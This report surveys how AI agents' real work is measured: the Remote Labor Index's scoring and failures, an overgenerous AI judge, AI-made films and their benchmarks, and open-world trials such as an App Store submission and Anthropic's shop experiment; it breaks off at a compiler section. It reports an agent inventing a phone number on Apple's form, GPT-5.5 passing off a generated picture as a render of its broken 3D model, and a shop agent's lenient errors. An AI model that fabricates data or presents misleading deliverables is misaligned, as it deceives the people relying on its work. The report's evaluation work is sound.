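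The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears because nearly every deliverable fails. Two judges who each approved a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more informative. They re-examined every deliverable that the judges had approved, and two of them re-judged 50 random cases and found no good work that the judges had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, however, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, which is more than twice the best score at the time.

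Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to agree less as AI work improved, because an empty file is easier to reject than a floor plan with one wrong measurement. Judges may then need more time than the original 20-minute limit and some experience in the field.

### The price of the whole bundle

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. To measure the effect on cost, Mazeika and colleagues also calculate *autoflation*, the percentage by which the cost of completing all the projects falls when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each:

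autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*

Here *H* is the professional's price for a project and *A* is the lowest cost at which any tested agent completed it. If no agent succeeded, *A* is infinite and the buyer pays the professional. Take three imaginary projects and two agents:

| Project | Professional | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $4 | $2 | $2 |
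| Game sound effects | $200 | $8 | Fails | $8 |
| Product animation | $700 | Fails | Fails | $700 |
| Total | $1,000 | | | $710 |

Agent 1 has an automation rate of 67%, but its autoflation is only 29% because the animation accounts for most of the cost. The first real results had a similar pattern. The best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), but those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value of $143,991.

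Autoflation overstates the saving in one respect, because it assumes the buyer knows in advance which agent will succeed at which project and leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work. It is also sensitive to judges' mistakes, because wrongly approving just one agent's work makes a project look cheap.

### How the first agents failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations in 2025. Many deliverables had more than one kind of fault:

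| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, missing source files |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The agents handed over the empty files and the eight-second video, which a simple script could have detected. The researchers trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially in architecture, games and web development. To check a game, for example, an agent has to play it and notice that the graphics look poor. The inconsistent house is a case of dependent parts, because each view might pass alone but the client can't use a set that doesn't match.

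The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and produced logos and advertisements. Manus completed two Halloween advertisements for Facebook that had to include supplied recipe pictures and a discount code. Much of this work takes one call to an image or audio tool, or a short program, and the result is easy to inspect.

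### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score rose slowly at first. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows 3.75% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.17% for Opus 4.6. Each project is worth only 0.42 percentage points, so that difference is a single project, and the leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. Then the scores rose much faster:

| Model | Results published | Automation rate | Successes this implies |
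|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 of 240 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1%, later 15.8% | 35 of 218, later 38 of 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 of 240 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

Fable 5 has two scores because its first run was incomplete. Early reports, such as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model during the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that the missing projects were spread evenly over fields and levels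 of difficulty, so the gap probably didn't distort the result much. The current score is 15.8%, which matches 38 successes in 240 projects. The researchers give no reason for the change, but they may have run the remaining projects after Anthropic restored access.

The July models also worked under much better conditions than the first agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the new setup:

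| | First results, 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default for agents operating a desktop | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Scaffold | Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold, or a general-purpose scaffold | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with added control of the desktop |
| Equipment | Tools for generating images, speech and video | Over 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor when needed |
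| Review | By the agent itself | By a separate critic agent |

The critic agent addresses the poor checking that spoiled much of the earlier work. The researchers added it because the worker agents rated their own output too highly. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The researchers report that the critic improved results but don't say by how much.

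The researchers didn't run the older models under the new conditions, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% came from better models. The scaffold may have mattered in 2025 too, when GPT-5 completed four projects working through a command line and two operating a desktop, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

Comparing models within the July results gives better evidence. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same tools and a critic, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Fable 5's spending limit was three times as high, but it also costs more to run, and the researchers set the limits so that few projects would reach them, so most of the difference in completed projects probably comes from the model.

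In 2025 a deliverable cost $2.34 to generate on average, a small amount compared with a $200 commission. If every Fable 5 run had used its full $150 limit, 240 attempts would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable deliverables, or about $950 for each success. The true figure must be lower, since most runs finished under the limit, but a buyer would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable deliverables.

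The November results come from Anthropic, which released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives no scaffold, budget or judging procedure for the RLI scores, so a further change in setup may explain part of the rise since July. It also lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. If both versions ran under the same conditions, the newer one completed more than twice as many projects.

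This jump was hard to predict from other benchmarks. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, Opus 5.5 scored 87.2% and Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%. On AA-Briefcase, the simulated business projects, Opus 5.5 was rated slightly higher in head-to-head comparisons (1800 against 1785) but scored about five points lower on the rubric. Yet Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5. The two models differed more on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, and on a test of reading charts. However, GPT-6 Astra read charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 and completed only half as many projects.

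The pass mark may explain some of this, because a nearly acceptable animation scores the same as an empty file. An agent can therefore improve for months with little effect on its automation rate and then pass many projects at once. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare agents' deliverables with each other. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons, although all the automation rates were still below 3%.

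### A ring, an advertisement and a bathroom

The July results include three projects on which Fable 5 came closer to professional work than the other models but still failed.

The first client wanted an engagement ring's rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced with a marquise cut (a long oval with pointed ends). The client supplied a photograph and a table of specifications, and asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were simple and rounded, which the researchers considered careless and unprofessional.

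The second project was an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company. It resembled the clip task described at the start in its length and supplied voice-over, but here the voice-over was the only input. The agent had to invent every image, match it to the narration, and "build trust in the brand", which no script can test. Newer models produced smoother animation that followed the audio better.

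For the third, the client supplied a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements of an apartment. The agent had to produce an accurate floor plan, six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs, with pictures and 3D models. The chosen layout also needed plans for lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes. The files all had to describe the same rooms, so an error in the floor plan would affect nearly everything else.

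GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of the bathroom that it delivered. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model, but the model was misshapen and had no surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture might have approved the work, even though a builder could not have used the model.

### An automatic judge that was too generous

Scoring a single model takes more than 130 hours of human work if three people each spend 11 minutes on each of 240 deliverables. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an AI judge, an agent that opened both deliverables in real programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version.

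The researchers tuned the AI judge on the work of four older systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human judges had approved 3.3% of that work, and the researchers set one threshold so that the AI judge would approve about the same share. They then used the same threshold to judge two newer models. The AI judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It overestimated the approval rates by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

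The AI judge approved GPT-5.5's work on about 43 projects, and the human judges approved it on 15. Even if the AI judge approved all 15 of those, about 28 of its approvals were wrong. A company that used such a judge to decide what to send to clients would send mostly unacceptable work.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automatic judge can help track relative progress but can't measure how much work AI can complete. Even its relative measurements can be inaccurate, though. The judge found GPT-5.5 about six times as successful as the older systems, while people found it about twice as successful.

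The researchers say this is because judging the work requires the skills that agents lack. The judge has to open the 3D project and examine its geometry to discover GPT-5.5's fake picture, and an agent that can't operate the software reliably won't do that. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval also fell short of human experts. The RLI result shows a further problem, which is that a judge tuned to match people's overall pass rate on older models can fail on newer ones, because the tuning fixed only how many deliverables it approved, not which ones. Older models often made obvious mistakes, but as models improve, more of their deliverables look good and have faults that only a careful inspection would find.

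The critic agent may have contributed too, although the researchers don't mention this. The newer models had revised their work until another AI agent approved it. That would remove the faults an AI can detect and leave the others, producing work that would mislead an AI judge. To test this, researchers could have both human and AI judges score the same model's deliverables with and without the critic.

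Human judges could make a milder version of the same mistake, since someone with 20 minutes may not measure every wall in a floor plan. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues could re-examine every approval because there were so few, but Fable 5.2's score implies 99 approvals for that model alone.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizon relies on the assumption that models succeed less often at longer tasks. Once the July models had passed enough projects to test this, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals and compared pass rates. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The Center concluded that a time horizon fitted the data poorly and decided not to report one.

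They explain this by the variety of the work. Current models can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it in real time. Models can finish other jobs in minutes that would take a person many hours, including some digital art and programming. The hours a job takes depend on what is laborious for people, and AI has different strengths.

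There were few successes to analyse, and freelancers had reported times for only 84% of the projects. Split into five groups, for example, GPT-5.5's 15 successes would average only three per group. But a decline as steep as the one on METR's tasks should still have been visible. With the typical slope on those tasks, a model that completed 30% of two-hour projects would complete only about 4% of 32-hour ones. The RLI results are good evidence against a decline that steep, but they can't rule out a gentle one.

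Longer projects might also be harder within each kind of work even if the overall success rate doesn't show it. Suppose a model completes 40% of short illustration projects and 30% of long ones, and 10% of short music projects and 5% of long ones. If illustration makes up 20% of the short projects and 60% of the long ones, and music makes up the rest, the model completes 16% of all short projects and 20% of all long ones. The overall rate rises with length because more of the long projects are illustration, which the model completes more often.

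The two benchmarks also measure length differently. A freelancer's hours include the time spent on every furniture layout and every clip, whereas METR ignores such repetition, so a long RLI project may contain many similar pieces instead of one long chain of decisions. The freelancers also rounded their times and relied partly on memory, which tends to hide any real relationship between length and difficulty.

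In its Economic Index report, Anthropic found the same pattern as METR in records of ordinary AI use. Claude's success rate fell as the time a person would need for the task increased. However, people choose what to give Claude, and they may rarely ask it for the floor plans and product animations in the RLI. Comparing short and long projects within one field could help reconcile the findings, but the RLI's 240 projects are spread across 23 categories, with only about ten in each.

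## Making a film: from single shots to a finished work

The tree-care advertisement in the Remote Labor Index was about 60 seconds long. A feature film is about 90 times as long, but film-makers showed at least two features in 2026 with images made entirely by generative models. People wrote nearly all of the scripts and chose and edited the shots, so the films are good evidence of what a team can do with AI but much weaker evidence of what an agent could do alone.

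### Which stages have tests

A film usually goes through seven stages, though a problem in a late stage often sends the makers back to an early one. *CineForge* (2026), which proposes a system of video-making agents, lists 15 benchmarks for generated video. They cover the middle stages much better than the beginning or the end.

| Stage | A decision that depends on the whole film | What the benchmarks test |
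|---|---|---|
| Idea | Is there enough story for 90 minutes? | Nothing |
| Script | Which early scene has to prepare the ending? | Whether the video shows the events in the prompt |
| Design | Will the hero's look still suit the last act? | Whether characters, objects and places stay the same |
| Shots | How long should the camera stay on a face? | Picture quality, motion, match with the prompt |
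| Editing | Which good scene slows the story and should go? | Continuity and transitions between shots |
| Sound | Where should the music stop so that its return has an effect? | Whether sound and picture fit together |
| Revision after viewings | What confused or bored people? | Nothing |

Suppose a test audience doesn't understand why a woman forgives her brother. The director could add a line to the script, hold longer on her face, or move an earlier scene. Every shot may be excellent, so scoring the shots individually would not reveal the problem or help the director choose a fix.

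### Scoring one shot, then several

The standard test for single clips is VBench, which has 16 measures. *EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses six of them: whether the subject keeps its appearance from frame to frame, whether the picture flickers, how smooth the motion is, how much motion there is, how attractive the image is, and its technical quality. The amount of motion is needed because a still photograph would score perfectly on flicker and smoothness. A clip can get top marks on all six even if a character's face changes in the next clip.

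Tests of several shots can compare them by converting each shot into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents what is in the picture, and calculating how similar the lists are. *ViMax* (2026), which describes another system of video-making agents, does this for every pair of shots in a story, so a story of 16 shots gives 120 comparisons. The method takes little computing power, but shots of two different women in the same kitchen may get a higher similarity score than shots of one woman in a kitchen and then in a forest.

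The alternative is to use an AI model as the judge. *MultiShotMaster* (2025) samples 20 frames from a video, with at least one from each shot, and has Gemini 2.5 answer four true-or-false questions about whether the setting is stable, the characters look the same, each action follows from the one before, and people and things keep their positions relative to each other. In a five-shot video, the model gets about four frames of each shot. It would detect a jacket that changes color, but it could easily miss an awkward pause, and it gets no audio, so it can't assess the spoken dialogue.

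He and colleagues combined both methods in a larger test. They took 140 episodes from existing narrative videos and had a language model rewrite them as scripts totaling 2,491 shots. Each script lists which characters, objects and places should appear in each shot. The 80 easy episodes have 8 to 12 shots each, and the 20 hard ones have 50. In one episode, something disappears for 48 shots before it returns, and the system has to draw it as it was.

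The scoring method used by He and colleagues gives a system no credit for drawing the same wrong character consistently. Suppose a character should appear in ten shots. A system draws her correctly in four, which match each other with an average score of 0.9, and draws the same wrong woman in the other six. A plain similarity score would reward the six wrong pictures for matching. This method counts them as zero, so the system gets 4 × 0.9 / 10, or 0.36.

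They tested three openly available systems and EntityMem, which they built themselves:

| | CineTrans | HoloCine | StoryMem | EntityMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical picture quality (0–100) | 68.6 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 66.0 |
| Scheduled characters present (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Characters match their description (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Same character recognizable across shots (0–1) | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

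CineTrans scored highest on VBench for picture quality but was the worst at keeping characters recognizable. Consistency also fell sharply as the gap between a character's appearances grew.

EntityMem does better with characters because it designs them before it makes any video. One agent writes a prompt for a portrait of each character, an image model produces several candidates, and the agent picks one. A second agent checks the portrait for mistakes. A third works out where everyone stands in each shot. The video model receives a character's portrait again each time that character returns. Human productions use character sheets and costume photographs in much the same way. The method didn't help with objects, where StoryMem did slightly better.

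EntityMem's lead in the last row is less reliable than it looks, because Gemini 2.5 both runs the agents that choose and check the portraits and grades the finished shots. The system may therefore favor output that Gemini scores highly. In a separate episode-by-episode comparison, EntityMem and StoryMem got almost the same ratings from the AI judge for character consistency across shots, so EntityMem's lead probably comes mostly from drawing the right person in the first place. StoryMem even scored higher on faces when consistency was measured with embeddings, 0.79 to 0.74, so the two automatic methods rank the systems differently on consistency.

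Other benchmarks test for continuity problems that a portrait can't fix. *PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,000 multi-shot segments to check whether a person's physical and emotional state carries over a cut. For example, a man who has just climbed out of a river should still be wet in the next shot, and probably still frightened. It also found a clear gap between picture quality and continuity. *DirectorBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems for making longer videos. The systems averaged 0.71 for giving users what they asked for but only 0.256 for transitions between shots, and the best system scored 0.356 for transitions.

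The videos in these tests are far shorter than a feature film. At 4.5 seconds a shot, the longest episodes in EntityBench would run for less than four minutes. The 35 stories in the ViMax test have 8 to 16 shots each, or roughly a minute. Most of the systems tested are research prototypes, and the commercial tools that film-makers used in 2026 may well be better.

### Agents that try to make the whole film

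*Better Call CineCrew* (September 2026) describes a system that turns a written story into a long film of many clips. Its developers found that existing tests didn't suit this kind of work, so they wrote their own. Gemini 3 Flash rates the film's cinematic language and storytelling. Programs and AI judgement together check whether people, props and rooms stay the same from clip to clip, and VBench scores general picture quality. The developers compared their system with two research systems and a commercial product, LTX-Studio, using stories from MovieBench, a collection of annotated films. The comparison can show which of the four systems an AI model rates highest, but not whether people would watch the top-rated film to the end. The AI ratings may also be unreliable, since the automatic judge in the Remote Labor Index approved far too much work even when it had a professional's version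 for comparison.

*FilmWorld* (2026) tests film adaptation with 15 novels, sorted into three levels of difficulty by number of characters, complexity of plot and richness of setting. Nine automatic measures cover presentation, consistency and fidelity to the book. Fidelity is easier to grade because the judge can compare the film with the book, but good adaptations often leave out characters or change the ending. For presentation, the judge splits the film into segments and rates the pictures, pacing and sound of each. A film made of well-paced segments can still be dull if they all have the same pace.

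Automatic judges need testing too. *CineForge* mentions SLVMEval, a benchmark that tests whether they can detect deliberate damage to long videos. A judge that misses the damage is unreliable, but passing the test shows only that it can recognize a worse version of the same film, which is much easier than recognizing a good film.

### *Critterz*: the tool disappeared first

In 2025 the producers of *Critterz*, an animated feature about woodland creatures, announced that they would make it with OpenAI's tools in nine months for under $30 million. eNCA's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut* reports that a major animated feature usually takes three years and costs $100–200 million. *Critterz* is based on a short film by Chad Nelson, a creative specialist at OpenAI. Human screenwriters wrote the script, and the producers hoped to premiere the feature at the Cannes Film Festival in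 May 2026.

They missed it. The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* attributed this partly to OpenAI's decision in March to close Sora, the video generator the production relied on. Buyers in Cannes saw only some early footage. Bloomberg's *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported that the producers were looking for a new AI partner and a distributor, and planned to release the film in the first quarter of 2027.

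The nine-month schedule failed, but this is poor evidence about what the tools could do, because nobody outside the production has seen a finished film. It does show a risk that benchmarks avoid by being short, which is that a model may be replaced before the work is finished. The new model will probably draw the same creatures a little differently, and the animators may then have to redo shots they had already approved.

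### *Hell Grind*: 64 attempts for every shot

Higgsfield, a company that sells access to AI video models, finished a 95-minute action fantasy called *Hell Grind*. It told Screen Daily that 15 directors, cinematographers and editors made the film in about two weeks for under $500,000, and that a comparable conventional film might cost $50 million. These figures come from a company advertising its product, and the two weeks exclude work on the idea and script, which the film-makers had developed over several years.

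For the first 25 minutes of the film, the team generated 16,181 clips and kept 253 shots, or one in 64. Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's chief executive, said that making the film felt like playing a slot machine, and that some shots with several characters took hundreds of attempts before everyone was in the right place. Some of the discarded clips may have been good, since a director may want several good versions to choose from.

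An imaginary film shows how much work the choosing can be:

| Illustration: a 90-minute film at 4.5 seconds a shot | One clip in 10 usable | One clip in 64 usable |
|---|---|---|
| Shots needed | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Clips to view | 12,000 | 76,800 |
| Viewing time at 30 seconds a clip | 100 hours | 640 hours |

Fifteen people could share even the larger number of hours, at about 43 each. But they couldn't split the viewing into fully independent shares, because whether a clip is usable depends on the clips before and after it. If half of the clips that look fine alone don't match their neighbors, the viewing time doubles. The person choosing clips also stops errors from compounding by discarding bad ones before anyone builds the next scene on them. An agent working alone would have to do this itself, and agents are bad at checking their own work.

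The team also had to write very detailed prompts. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports that each prompt produced about 15 seconds of footage and was often around 3,000 words long. The prompts specified the camera, lens and lighting, and included instructions to respect gravity. Separate prompts of that length for all 253 shots would total about 760,000 words, more than *War and Peace*, so the team must have reused much of the text. Even so, before the model started, people had already made most of the decisions that a client's brief would leave open.

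Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026) reports about 100 hours of generated material for the whole film. At 15 seconds each, the clips for the first 25 minutes alone would total 67 hours. Either the remaining 70 minutes needed far fewer attempts, or many clips were shorter, or one of the figures is wrong.

Headlines also said that *Hell Grind* had premiered at the Cannes Film Festival. The A.V. Club reports that a festival spokesperson denied this. Higgsfield had shown the film at an industry event in the same town.

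Two independent reviewers broadly agreed about the film's characters and dialogue but not its fights. Barlow, who saw it in London as Higgsfield's guest, wrote in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* (2026) that the characters stayed consistent and the story mostly held together, but that people never seemed real and the dialogue was sometimes unintentionally funny, as when a character about to die says "Cool!" The reviewer in JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026) also thought the character designs fairly consistent, although one character briefly has a British accent, and found the dialogue "painfully awkward". Barlow considered the fights the best part, while JoBlo's reviewer thought they lacked weight and choreography. Barlow called the film a proof of concept, and JoBlo's reviewer called it tedious. Notebookcheck found that early online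 comments were also mostly negative, with some praise for the consistency.

*Hell Grind* therefore did fairly well on what multi-shot benchmarks measure, but people still didn't much like it. This suggests that a watchable film needs stable characters but also much more. It is less clear how much of the consistency came from the models, because the team threw away so many clips. The film's form may also have helped. It began as a series, and JoBlo's reviewer noticed that it still falls into segments of about twenty minutes, which need less connecting them than the parts of one continuous story would.

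### Who wrote the bad dialogue?

Reviewers criticized the dialogue more than the visuals, so it matters who wrote it. Higgsfield says people wrote the script, except for a few short filler moments written by AI. Mashrabov thought those moments were noticeably weaker than the rest. This is one person's opinion of a few lines, but he had little reason to criticize AI writing, since the film was meant to advertise AI.

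JoBlo's reviewer suspected that the film-makers, who come from Kazakhstan, had used AI to write or translate some of the dialogue. If AI translated it, the fault in the dialogue came from the translation rather than from the writers or the video model. Viewers can't tell from the finished film which happened.

A script is easier to study separately. Readers can also judge it without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it, whereas AI-generated pictures are often recognizable. *The Script is All You Need* (2026) describes agents that turn a piece of dialogue into a shooting script and then into video. An AI critic rates whether the script divides the scene into sensible shots, gives enough detail to film and follows a logical order. A panel of professional directors and screenwriters rates its artistic quality. The panel is a sensible addition because a script could meet all three of the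 critic's criteria and still have dull dialogue.

### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*: a year of work by 31 people

On 4 December 2026 a second feature, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, opened in a Los Angeles cinema. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) describes it as the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature, with every image made using generative AI. The director, Zack London, had built a following with short science fiction videos online.

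"Fully AI" applies only to the film's pictures. According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), human actors perform all the voices, and people made the music too. London says that about 31 people worked on the film and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all 31 had kept those hours, the total would be about 97,000 hours. The true figure is probably much lower, since the 31 include voice actors and composers, who are unlikely to have worked full time all year. But even a tenth of that total would be several times what 15 people could do in two weeks. London compares the tools to a new form of computer-generated imagery, which mainly let a small team create scenes it could not otherwise have afforded.

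The producer, Edward Saatchi, has told cinemas that the film is "human-made", with a human story and a human team. The press has mostly called it an AI film. Both descriptions are partly right, but neither helps much in judging how much of the work AI can do. For that, the makers would have to publish who or what did each stage, how many attempts it took and how many hours people spent on it.

The film is also an anthology of four stories set in a shared world (Camp, 2026, *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*). As with the segments of *Hell Grind*, this means characters and plots have to stay consistent for less time. Nobody has yet shown that these methods can sustain one closely connected story for 90 minutes.

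### Can taste be a measure?

The first audience reviews of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* were mixed. Camp quotes one reviewer who found it boring and badly written, another who found it "deeply resonant", and a third who admired the pictures but felt sleepy. No critics had reviewed the film yet, and Camp notes that nobody can tell whether the audience reviewers had seen it.

An average rating would hide how much viewers disagree about a film. If ten people each give one film 5 out of 10, and another film gets five 9s and five 1s, both average 5, but only the second has found an audience. For work with no correct answer, researchers should publish the spread of ratings and who gave them. Chen and colleagues' *DirectorBench* partly does this by scoring videos for seven user profiles. It is easier to judge whether a video is good for a particular sort of viewer than whether it is good in general,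 provided that real viewers of that sort agree with the profile.

Viewers also judge a film by whether it is labeled as AI-made. *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) describes strong resistance among younger audiences to the idea of AI-made films. A low rating from such a viewer may accurately reflect what they want to watch, but it is weak evidence of the film's quality. Researchers could hide the films' origin, as OpenAI did with the deliverables in GDPval, but this would work only once the pictures no longer look artificial.

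Experts have more practice at explaining what is wrong, but they also disagree, as GDPval's graders often did even with a written brief to judge by. Experts may also judge how a film was made rather than how good it is. In November the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for its animation prize because its rules define animation as a human craft.

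Human judgement is still useful. The reviewers of *Hell Grind* saw it separately but agreed that the characters were consistent and the dialogue was poor. They disagreed about the fights, which suggests that a larger panel should report the split in opinion on that question instead of a score. A reasonable study would show the same people several AI-made and conventional films with similar budgets. It would ask for an overall verdict, and also whether they could follow the story, where they lost interest, and whether they would have kept watching at home. The conventional films are essential because many films made by people are boring, so a poor rating for an AI-made film means little without the same audience's ratings of conventional ones.

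Ticket sales are a way to judge a film without a panel, and figures for *Gods Don't Give Gifts* will be available after its wide release on 22 January 2027. But its director, London, has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, and a director without that following might sell far fewer tickets to the same film.

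## One-off trials in the real world: a shop, a compiler and other long jobs

*Hell Grind* and *Critterz* were each a single attempt at a long job, and their makers published little about who or what did each part. Kapoor and colleagues argue that single attempts can be good evidence if researchers run and document them carefully. They call such trials *open-world evaluations* and list five features. The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services, on a job that would take a person days or weeks. The researchers run only one job or a few, remove incidental obstacles for the agent, and judge the outcome mainly by reading the agent's logs, which record its actions and reasoning. A trial can qualify without all five features, as the compiler project described below does even though its agents had no internet access.

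Researchers need many attempts to estimate how often an agent succeeds, but one success may be enough to show that it can do a job at all, given a generous budget and some help. Kapoor and colleagues want these single successes mostly as early warnings, since something that is expensive and awkward for an agent today may soon be cheap and common.

### Publishing an app

For their first trial in the CRUX project, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the publishing process than in the code. Publishing requires security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and a review by Apple. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold.

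The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, filled in the forms and submitted everything in 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied, at first every five minutes. Partway through the wait, without being told to save money, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost about $8,400.

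People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules, such as a block on programs approving a two-factor login, or to a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the team had already given it.

The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, though it had asked the team for help with the login. Nobody would have noticed this from the outcome. The researchers had told the agent that they would count unnecessary requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page has a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so approval is a low standard of quality, much as passing the tests was for code. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial couldn't show how the agent would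 have handled a rejection.

Preparing the agent's computer and accounts took about eight hours of human work and $50. A spammer would have to do that only once to submit thousands of apps, so the researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the company's chat system. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

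The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful items, but it lost money. Anthropic plots the losses without giving a total in the text. Employees had started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, and the agent quoted prices without checking the cost. Anthropic traces the steepest drop to a batch of metal cubes that the agent sold for less than it had paid.

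Most of its other mistakes also involved giving in to customers or neglecting profit. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a cola that employees could take free from the fridge next door. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also spent a night and a morning writing as if it were a person, and promised to wear a blue blazer and red tie to deliver orders. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

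The next phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared as the shop expanded to New York and London. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and had customer records, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. The stock list showed what each item had cost. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a simple procedure that made the agent look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request. The agent then quoted customers higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic.

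Anthropic installed a second AI agent as chief executive, but it helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the full price with both. The executive agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It was a poor check on the shopkeeper because it ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses.

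Nobody can tell from this how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools, instructions and procedures also changed, and employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. Employees who still wanted to cause trouble were able to. The shopkeeper and its executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, the agent offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Kapoor and colleagues recount that Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system, and the reporters talked it into giving away its stock.

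Andon Labs has since given a Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a San Francisco store and the power to hire staff. In Fortune (2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson says he doesn't think people could run the original vending business much better. He also says that agents now run whole shops and cafés without a human making decisions. This would be a large advance in a year, but Petersson has an interest in the claim, and the comparison with people is his opinion.

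### A compiler written by 16 agents

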